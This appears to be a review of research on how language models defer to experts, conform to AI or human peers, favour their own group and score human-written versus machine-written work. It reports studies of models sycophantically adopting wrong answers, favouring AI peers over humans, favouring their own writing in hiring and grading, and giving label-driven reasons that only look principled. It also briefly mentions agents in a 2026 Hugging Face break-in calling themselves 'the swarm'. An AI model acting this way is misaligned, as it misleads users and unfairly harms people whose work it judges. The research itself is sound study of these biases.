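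Two other experiments cover parts of this design. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, kept the adviser human and varied only the rank. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. The clearest example they report is a small DeepSeek-R1 model on medical exam questions. It was right 54.3% of the time without a hint, and its accuracy changed as follows:

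| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The model's accuracy was 92.4% when a hint attributed to a physician was right and 18.7% when it was wrong. A right hint attributed to a first-year student made the model less accurate than no hint, as if the student's endorsement counted against the answer.

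Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models. But they read each model's answer from its probabilities for the options, without letting it write out any reasoning first, so their result does not show that models still defer after reasoning.

The other experiment, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, included a machine source. It gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) questions they could answer correctly, each with a claim for a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. An unnamed friend or acquaintance had less influence than the user.

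Results from an automated lookup tool were particularly influential, and the effect on most models was nearly as large when the user reported what the tool had returned. This suggests that apparent reliability matters more than whether the source is human. However, a tool described as looking up the answer is more like an answer key than a forecasting algorithm, so the result doesn't show that models would rank a specialised algorithm above a human specialist.

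### Is it a mistake to defer to an expert label?

The word "expert" is ordinarily evidence that advice is reliable. Each model in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment saw one question at a time, so it could not know that the experts were right only half the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct. By that standard, a high rate of following wrong experts is not enough to show bias.

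A simple calculation strengthens this defence. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Each expert's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, and nine matching answers multiply them by about 2,000. A judge that was 90% sure of the opposite answer should therefore switch. In the experiment, the models mostly kept their correct answers on BoolQ and StrategyQA, so on these assumptions they deferred too little.

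Running the same calculation backwards gives the adviser accuracy that would justify Llama 3.3's average shift. Nine independent advisers would each need to be right about 71% of the time if they were experts, 60% if they were LLMs and 56% if they were friends. An accuracy of 71% is plausible for a specialist answering a yes/no question.

But the assumption of independence overstates the value of the experts' opinions. Experts who learned from the same textbooks make the same mistakes, so nine of them provide less information than nine independent experts would. On BoolQ, the model was also given the relevant passage, so the experts had less to add.

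Deferring to the experts can also lower accuracy. The models were right on about 89% of BoolQ questions without help, so experts who were right could add at most 11 points of accuracy, while experts who were wrong removed about 25. With experts right half the time, the net loss was at least 7 points. The group would have to be right at least 69% of the time for deference to raise accuracy. Nine real experts who all agreed would probably be right that often, but anyone can type "domain experts" into a prompt, so much of the disagreement depends on whether the label is accurate.

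A sensible judge would also defer more when it was unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models do this by having a user, sometimes presented as an expert in the field, push back on their answers to economics questions. For GPT-5.4, the user's expertise changed only how steeply the rate of yielding rose with the model's uncertainty. For Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, it instead raised the baseline rate of yielding, which is harder to defend as a use of evidence.

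Models are also poor at judging reliability when the prompt doesn't state it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. The models changed their estimates barely more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. If models deferred to experts because they weigh sources carefully, they should have weighed these sources carefully too. A simpler explanation is that models respond to explicit mentions of a credential.

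Newer models discount a source with no credentials, but discounting does not fully explain how they respond. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared the phrases "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that" before the same piece of information. In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model's probability estimate moved 2 to 9 percentage points less after "Someone said that". In many of them, the estimate also moved in the wrong direction more often, which simple discounting would not cause.

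Deferring to the "expert" label is a reasonable default when a model has no better evidence. It becomes a bias when the model follows the label despite having a decisive passage, solid knowledge of its own or a record of the adviser's performance. Models can sometimes use such records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time from past interactions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

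### Do more capable models discount advice?

The judge's own competence is a separate question from the adviser's. Among people, the national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues discounted all advice, and newer studies of AI advice have found similar patterns. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors often overrode an AI's correct assessments, while people without tutoring experience followed them more consistently and became more accurate. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more investment expertise moved less toward an AI's advice, although they rated its moral trustworthiness higher.

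Some of this discounting is rational. Suppose an adviser who is right 80% of the time answers NO to a yes/no question. A judge that was 60% sure of YES should drop to 27% and switch to NO, while a judge that was 95% sure should drop to 83% and stay with YES. Discounting becomes a fault when the judge also rejects advice that would have corrected its mistakes.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both resistance and receptivity in 23 models with published weights. Each model first answered alone and was then told that four other models all preferred a different answer. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers for the group's wrong one on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts.

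More accurate models conformed less, giving up fewer of their own answers for the group's. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Lucky guesses, which are easy to abandon and make up a larger share of a weak model's correct answers, don't seem to explain the MMLU correlation. It was still −0.62 when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that the model had kept when one wrong peer challenged it.

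The more accurate models also tended to accept fewer corrections when they were wrong and the group was right (r = −0.42 on MMLU and −0.32 on GPQA), although with only 23 models the GPQA correlation could be due to chance. This pattern resembles that of the tutors who overrode good advice.

The number of parameters did not predict conformity in that experiment. The correlation on MMLU was 0.01 for models with 2.4 to 70 billion active parameters. But *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reported that larger models were more independent of a group's answers, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were better at keeping correct answers when a user disagreed.

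These results are consistent if size helps mainly by making a model more knowledgeable. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found that accuracy generally rose with size, whereas Hussain and Nielbo mixed 19 model families released over several years, so a new small model could know more than an old large one. They also found that models conformed much less on the subjects they knew better (r = −0.92 across 57 subjects). The same model can therefore respond to advice like an expert on one topic and like a novice on another.

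The closest match to the human experts comes from two newer models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 took less advice from both sources and distinguished less between them, as Logg and colleagues' professionals did. Half of the suggestions were correct, so some of that resistance lowered its accuracy. This is only one pair of models, and the paper compared a user with a credible source, not a human with a machine.

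More capable models do not seem to judge sources better. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at giving reliable sources more weight.

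## Do models side with other AI systems?

Testing the effect of the word "human" on its own requires advisers described as ordinary humans, because expert labels add credentials. Two lines of reasoning lead to opposite predictions about how models will weigh ordinary humans' advice.

The first prediction treats human algorithm aversion as partly a preference for one's own kind. A language model's own kind would be other AI systems, so it should reverse the human pattern and give AI advice more weight than human advice. The second prediction is based on the training data. People wrote most of it, and much of it expresses wariness of machines, so models should pick up that attitude and favour humans, as they did in the 2024 trust ratings.

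The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because human text also records many cases of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. A model could learn that habit and apply it to whatever group it belongs to in the prompt, including "AI assistants". A preference for AI would then also be an attitude learned from humans, not evidence of loyalty to other machines.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

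Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a classic social psychology test in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. In 1951, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about 32% of those trials.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models with published weights from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models dated from 2024 or early 2025 and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine multiple-choice tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, science exam questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If the model answered correctly, the researchers asked the same question in a new conversation that also showed the answers of seven "previous participants". All seven had chosen the same wrong option without giving a reason. The conformity rate is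 the share of these trials in which the model switched to that option.

Without any labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. In another condition, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and humans, and each answer was labeled "AI assistant" or "human participant". The models then conformed in 17.4% of trials when all seven peers were labeled as AI assistants and in 11.8% when all seven were labeled as human. The increase from 13.3% was statistically significant (p = .0075), but the decrease was not (p = .30).

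Those comparisons change two things at once, because the labelled prompts also tell the model what it is. Comparing the AI majority with the human majority is cleaner, since only the peers' label differs. Out of 1,000 questions that a model could answer correctly alone, it would abandon the correct answer on about 174 when the peers are labelled as AI and 118 when they are labelled as human. That is a gap of 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 7.8. The direction of the gap favours the own-kind prediction, although the 12 models come from only three developers and so are not 12 independent cases.

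The researchers also divided the peers in two other ways. One separated the model's own family from "GPT models", and the other assigned the model to "Group Blue" without explaining what the groups meant.

| Own group and other group | Conformity to own group | Conformity to other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
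| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

The gap was more than twice as large with the meaningless colour labels as with the AI and human labels. Soffer and colleagues' claim that the boundary between AI and humans produced the strongest favouritism towards the model's own group rests on a one-point difference, 17.4% against 16.4%. The three conditions differ far more in how the models treated outsiders. The models discounted Group Green and GPT heavily and humans hardly at all.

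As a human comparison, Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment published in 1990 by Dominic Abrams and colleagues. Conformity was 58% when the wrong answers came from the participants' own group and 8% when they came from another group, compared with a neutral rate of 32%. The neutral rate matches Asch's and may come from his study, so the 50-point gap between the two groups is the safer figure. In models, even the colour labels produced only about a quarter of that gap. The human participants also answered in public, where disagreeing with one's own group can be embarrassing, while the models had no audience.

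### One peer with the right answer

Asch found that a single ally who gave the correct answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the unlabelled version of the model experiment, replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one did not significantly change the models' average conformity (13.3% and 14.1%). The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while five smaller ones conformed more.

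When the other six peers were AI assistants and the correct one was human, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0%. The human's correct answer seems to have pushed models towards the wrong one. This result is barely significant (p = .045), and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. But a correct outsider also raised conformity in the other two divisions, by 5 to 6 points, and the evidence there is stronger. A correct AI ally made no significant difference, whether the majority was AI or human.

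Soffer and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to act on a set of code reviews. If several AI reviewers approve a change and one human objects, the objection might make the agent agree more strongly with the AI reviewers.

### When the model reasons first

For all the figures above, the researchers told the models to give only the letter of their answer. When they repeated the experiment but told the models to explain their reasoning first, conformity to unlabelled peers halved, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the effects of group membership shrank even more.

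| Own group and other group | Gap, answer only | Gap, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 9.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |

With reasoning, the gap between AI and human peers was no longer significant (p = .21), while the other two gaps were. Lower overall conformity doesn't fully explain this, because the relative gap also shrank. The models conformed to AI peers about 1.5 times as often as to human peers without reasoning, but only about 1.1 times as often with it. Having one correct human among six wrong AI assistants also no longer backfired, and instead reduced conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%.

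Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the second column probably describes them better. The first column still matters for small, cheap models and for systems that run without reasoning to save money.

Every majority in the experiment was wrong, so a model that ignored its peers completely would have scored perfectly. Soffer and colleagues cite other research in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority. Their own experiment can't show whether reasoning helps models weigh their peers' answers better or just makes them harder to persuade.

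### Dividing points between groups

Conformity is only one way to take sides. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used another method from social psychology, in which participants divide points between two recipients and receive none from their own choice. The researchers ran 64 agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and in one condition randomly split the agents into two groups.

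An agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the payoffs for two recipients. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, and column 7 gave 12 to each. When the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the second did not, the average choice was about column 4, which paid 15 and 9. When both belonged to the same group, the agents' choices were close to column 7. Two other versions changed how much the second recipient lost for each point the first gained, and the agents favoured their own group in those too.

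In another condition, the agents learned that everyone in the other group was human, and the favouritism disappeared. Their average choice between an agent and a human ranged from column 6.7 to 7.0 across the three versions, about the same as between two members of one group. The agents would have chosen lower columns if they preferred their own kind and higher columns if they preferred humans, so the result fits neither prediction.

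Wang and colleagues argue that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains its usual favouritism. It is also possible that "human" did not mean an outsider to these agents, because their profiles described each of them as a middle-school student with a name, a gender and hobbies, not as an AI.

The result is also limited to an old model and to a task in which the model gives up nothing by being generous. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested arbitrary group labels on 15 OpenAI and three Claude models, first asking them to divide ten points they could not keep, then letting them keep some. The table shows how many more points the labels led a model to give a member of its own group than a member of the other group, before it had seen how anyone else behaved.

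| Model | Giving costs nothing | Model can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The three newest models split the points about evenly, but they responded to examples of what others had done. Chen showed them ten invented rounds in which each group favoured itself, then hid the group labels and asked for a new division. GPT-6 Astra gave 5.6 more points to the candidate from its own group, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 5.7 more and Claude Opus 5.5 gave only 0.8 more. When the invented rounds showed their own group favouring the other one, all three models also favoured the other group.

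Chen concludes that the models copy the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to a group. The experiment included no humans, so it did not test whether agents would also copy AI systems they saw favouring one another over people. Agents can also develop a shared identity without an experimenter assigning one. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective", according to the investigations that Soffer and colleagues cite.

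### Which kind is the model's own?

A model told to play a person may decide who is in its group based on that role. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B short personas, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logic. Two peers, one with a similar persona (such as a data scientist) and one with a different persona (such as an artist), then recommended different answers to a question.

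When both peers were wrong, the models usually adopted the similar peer's answer more often than the dissimilar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, the difference was 0 to 4 percentage points when the two peers were about equally similar to the model's persona. When one peer was almost identical to the persona and the other had nothing in common with it, the difference grew to about 20 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 36 for Qwen3-8B. With such a pair, GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when the similar peer was right and 58% when the dissimilar peer was right.

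A data scientist may look more competent than an artist on a technical question. This difference should partly cancel out across varied personas, because a peer who resembles a farmer isn't especially likely to know physics. The favouritism also shrank towards zero when the researchers hid the personas.

Lei and colleagues did not label any peer as AI or human, and the models answered without reasoning. Still, their result changes what the own-kind prediction means, because a model's "own kind" may depend on its assigned role. An agent playing a human physician might then side with humans. Soffer and colleagues always told the models their true identity, so they did not test this possibility. A direct test would give the same model an AI role in one condition and a human role in the other, and check whether its preference reverses.

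*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing AI and human peers in a conversation. The researchers paired two copies of the same model, and did this with eight models with published weights, including Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GLM 4.7 Flash. One copy was a plain AI, and the other played either a person, such as a Black physician, or that person's AI assistant. The two discussed questions from three fairness benchmarks, and the researchers counted how often the plain AI switched to its partner's answer after a disagreement.

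They then compared conversations that disclosed the partner's identity with anonymous ones to check whether disclosure had a different effect for people than for assistants. Only one combination of model and description showed a significant difference on all three benchmarks. In that case, Phi-4 Mini became less receptive to an older person than to an older person's AI assistant.

That one case fits the own-kind prediction, but it is an exception among dozens of combinations. The comparison was also weak, because an assistant that speaks for a physician is partly a human source. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, so the near absence of an effect agrees with what Soffer and colleagues found when models reasoned first.

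### Why did the models not discount humans?

In the answer-only experiment, the conformity rate was 11.8% with a human majority, even though humans were an out-group, compared with 4.2% with Group Green. Soffer and colleagues suggest two reasons.

One possible explanation is that developers train models to take human input seriously, which may cancel the usual discount for outsiders. This can be only part of the reason, because a model trained to agree with people in general should have followed the human majority most, but the models followed the AI majority more. The training also mainly rewards pleasing the user, and the seven humans in the prompt were not users. Soffer and colleagues add that the published guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic cover whose instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight it should give another AI's answer when the two disagree.

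They also suggest that the models took the unlabelled "participants" for humans. If so, the 13.3% condition already measured conformity to a human majority, which would explain why adding the human label made no significant difference. This suggestion doesn't explain why the models followed human outsiders so much more than green ones.

A third possibility is that models follow the AI more often because they infer that an AI assistant would do better on a science exam than an ordinary person in a study. Hou and Jung's participants also gave more weight to an "AI" than to another online worker, which a preference for their own kind can't explain. On this comparison, people and models both favor the AI.

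Competence can't explain everything, however, because the colours carried no information about accuracy. The small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models also followed their own family more than they followed GPT models, even though accuracy alone would have been a good reason to prefer GPT. The models therefore probably favour their own group to some extent, but nobody has measured how much of the 5.6-point gap this explains. Giving the AI and human peers identical records of accuracy would help to separate the effects of favouritism and competence.

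### Ordinary humans and human experts

These findings are consistent with the models' strong deference to humans labelled as experts if a credential matters more to them than group membership. Soffer and colleagues tested nearly this by describing the peers as AI systems with or without a safety credential, such as having passed a safety audit. In one condition, the model itself lacked the credential, so the credentialed peers were outsiders, but it still conformed to them in 18.9% of trials, compared with 11.8% for peers that also lacked it.

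Bajaj and Tiganj likewise found that the credibility label mattered more than the structure of the group. Since a model risks no embarrassment by disagreeing, they interpret this as a learned rule of thumb that expert framing is strong evidence.

Labeling an adviser simply as human seems to have much the same effect as the earlier study's "friend" label, which gave a person no more influence than an LLM. In the newer experiment, human participants had less influence than AI assistants when the models answered without reasoning, and about the same influence when the models reasoned first. The comparison is approximate because a friend has a relationship with the user, while a study participant is a stranger.

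The similarity may not extend beyond questions with a right answer. When Marioriyad and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two short stories, the models clearly favored a plain human label over an LLM label. An ordinary person has no special authority on a science exam, but a model may well associate good fiction with human authors.

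## How do models score human work?

Language models increasingly grade, rank and select what people produce. Employers use them to screen résumés, as *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), leading economics journals began in 2026 to check submissions with an AI tool before publication. In these cases, the AI rates finished work instead of weighing advice.

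A model that scores texts can favour humans or machines in two ways. A label effect is a change in the score when researchers change only the stated author. A text effect is a difference between the scores of human-written and machine-written texts when the model sees no labels. Both are often called "AI bias", but one can favour humans while the other favours machines.

### Swapping the names on literary passages

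For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) picked 30 styles from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in each of the 30 styles. The judges, 556 people and 13 models, compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched the style. They saw either no labels, true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4") or the same labels swapped.

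| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose a text 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labelled "human" than when it was labelled "AI", and the models chose it 34.3 points more often. Without labels, the models had no overall preference between the two versions. They chose GPT-4's text 19.6 points less often with true labels than with none, and 14.7 points more often with swapped labels.

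The direction of the models' shift fits people's greater aversion to algorithms on subjective tasks. The models' shift was 2.5 times as large as people's, but their preference about authorship was not necessarily 2.5 times as strong, because a forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference in a judge that answers as consistently as a model does. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average, with Llama 4 Maverick shifting least and GPT-3.5 Turbo most.

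Queneau's name might have influenced the judges more than the word "human" did. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the model experiment with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shifts were similar in size both times.

They also tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. The 13 models and GPT-4 each rewrote the story in all 30 styles, and each of the 14 then judged all the versions against Queneau's. The models chose the AI text 39.9% of the time under true labels and 65.7% under swapped ones, a shift of 25.8 points. The result therefore holds for many AI writers, but Queneau was the only human writer, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

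### The reasons change with the label

In this second experiment, the models gave a short reason for each choice. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of reasons in which one model discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and when it did, it usually used the same standards to support the other text. In 1,204 pairs, the model discussed in both reasons how well the texts followed a formal rule, and in 30.1% of those it used this point to support different texts. Arguments about clarity switched in only 9.0% of pairs.

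One of the 30 styles is a lipogram, which must not contain the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. In the first experiment, models chose the faulty version in 28.9% of cases when it was correctly labelled and 63.9% when it was mislabelled as human work. GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose it less often when it was mislabelled (18.2%, down from 38.7%), but each condition had just over 30 people, so the fall could be due to chance.

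The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study never mentioned the labels when giving their reasons. The Queneau experiment shows that such reasons can look like sound criticism and still change with the label. An applicant who asks why a model rejected their work may therefore get a plausible explanation that would have been the opposite if the work had carried a different name.

### Health answers and faulty arguments

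In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of label and text together. They had GPT-4o write a second answer to each of 150 health questions that professionals had answered. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5 under the labels "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated".

All eight models rated an answer higher when it was labelled as human-written, and most of the differences were significant. But when the two labels were balanced, all eight rated GPT-4o's answers above the professionals'.

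Forty people without medical training rated some of the same answers and showed both preferences too:

| Author of the answer | People's rating, human label | People's rating, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The text affected these people's ratings more than the label did. GPT-4o's answers labeled as AI scored slightly higher than the professionals' answers labeled as human.

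Sun and colleagues then measured attention in six models with published weights. Attention determines how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next step of the computation. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer did, and the difference was larger for the human label. But a meaningless label, "[TAG]", received the most attention of all, so high attention to a label evidently doesn't show that the models trusted it.

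The measure of uncertainty is more informative. The models spread their probability more widely over the five possible scores when the label said AI than when it said human, and the meaningless label produced about the same spread as the human one. The models therefore seem to have been less certain because of what the AI label meant, not just because a label was present.

Labels do not always sway models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw one source label or none. People rated the logic of the faulty comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written and 2.40 when they had no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated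 the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between individual labels.

This is the reverse of the Queneau result, where the models were more easily swayed than people. Differences between models can't fully explain the reversal, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the Queneau judges, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the health answers.

The question put to the judge may matter more. Trust in a health answer can reasonably depend partly on who wrote it, but whether a comment contains a fallacy does not depend on its author. The lipogram is a problem for this explanation, because anyone can check for a forbidden letter without knowing who wrote the text. But the Queneau judges saw both labels side by side and had to choose, while Nahar and colleagues' judges rated one comment at a time. Seeing the "human" and "AI" labels together may lead a model to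 rely on them even when the task has a correct answer.

### Telling a model that the work is its own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own work. A model might give its own text a high score because it favours the style or because the text is good. To remove the effect of style, the researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose ingredients for a story instead of writing continuous text. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

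Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. After that, judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher, which is effectively zero.

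They next paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 for selections described as the judge's own and 4.5 for those attributed to another model. The estimated effect of the label was 0.43 points, and the selection's true source had no significant effect.

Six of the ten models raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for other work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for other work. When the same ten models scored research proposals on a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

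An AI label therefore raises scores, rather than lowering them, when it names the judge itself. This resembles the finding that some models conformed more to AI peers than to human ones, except that the lower-scoring label here also named a language model. None of the selections carried a human label, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would treat a person's work next to their own.

### Three newer models and a filename

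In the newest work on labels, Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in a document from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename in the prompt, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". In the first experiment, he collected 10,944 scores for four of his own unpublished texts. In the second, he used 90 texts written by models from the same three companies.

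His first analysis compared the AI names with a baseline that averaged the name Sergey with no name at all. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Popov's texts 0.12 points more under AI names, an apparent preference for machines. But Claude also scored a file without a name about 0.25 points below one from Sergey. Combining Popov's published comparisons gives the difference between the three AI names and the human names alone:

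| Judge | AI names minus human names, human-written texts | AI names minus human names, AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.22 | −0.13 |

Claude's preference for AI names nearly disappears in the first column, and all three judges favour human names in the second. The direction is the same as in the older models, but the effects are small.

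The effects on single documents were much larger than the averages. Claude scored an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. These differences are large, given that Claude's average scores for the four documents were only 1.9 points apart.

Popov also estimated how much of the variation between labels was consistent across documents. For the AI-written texts, the share was about 63% for GPT and Gemini but only 18% for Claude. Knowing Claude's average label effect would therefore be little help to someone submitting a single document.

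Even the way the document reaches the model can affect the score. In Popov's main experiment, the exam answer scored 0.69 points higher with Claude's name than with no name. He repeated the comparison in a small check with one Claude model as the judge. The bonus disappeared when he put the text in the prompt and became a deduction of 0.28 points when he uploaded the file.

### What models choose when nobody is named

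Most job applications and product listings have no label showing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested how models choose without such labels. The models chose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, one with a human-written description and the other with a machine-written one.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed the results from the published data. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote descriptions of products, papers and films, and the same five chose between machine-written and human-written descriptions. Averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and judge, they chose the machine-written description 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. Depending on the judge, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions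 77 to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models made these choices in early 2025 and are now old.

In models that tend to pick the first option, the true preference for machine text may have been stronger than the measured one. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), gives an example. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90% of the remaining cases. Each pair appears in both orders, so the first-option picks split evenly between the two texts, and the measured preference is only 58% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

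Quality as human readers see it can't explain why the models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, because human research assistants in the 2024 version chose those descriptions only 28% of the time. For scientific papers, GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. The research assistants chose its abstracts 60% of the time, so they partly shared the models' preference, and Laurito and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

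The human comparison also has weaknesses. It was small, the research assistants were not real customers, and Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that models might be better shoppers than people.

The models were choosing a product, not judging the writing. Both descriptions referred to the same item, so better writing was not evidence of a better purchase. The prompt told the model to choose even if the products were functionally identical, so the preference did not harm the client, though it would harm a seller who wrote the description without AI.

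The résumé study, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, addresses the quality objection by controlling for content quality. The models still preferred résumés they had generated themselves over those written by humans or generated by other models. The bias against human-written résumés was particularly large.

### Its own style, or any machine's?

The résumé result suggests that each model prefers its own writing, but Żatuchin found little sign of this in the product, paper and film choices. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the judging model's habits (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected a 10-point preference but could easily have missed a 3-point one. In these older models, the shared preference for machine-written text was far larger than any preference for a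 model's own.

Two of the three newer models seem to favour their own company's writing. In Popov's second experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol scored unlabelled texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. The expected scores accounted for the quality of each family's texts and the strictness of each judge, so general quality can't explain the differences. All the texts came from models, so the figures do not show how the judges treat human writing.

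Style may account for part of the disagreement, because a judge can favour a familiar way of writing without knowing who wrote the text. Self-preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues removed the prose, and Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

### Favouring the human label and the machine's text

The science-fiction version of Queneau's story shows how both effects can work on a single piece of writing. Queneau fills the scene with invented alien words, while GPT-4 mostly replaces the bus with a space shuttle. Haverals and Martin report how often the judges chose GPT-4's version:

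| Labels | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% (30 of 38) | 50.0% (15 of 30) |
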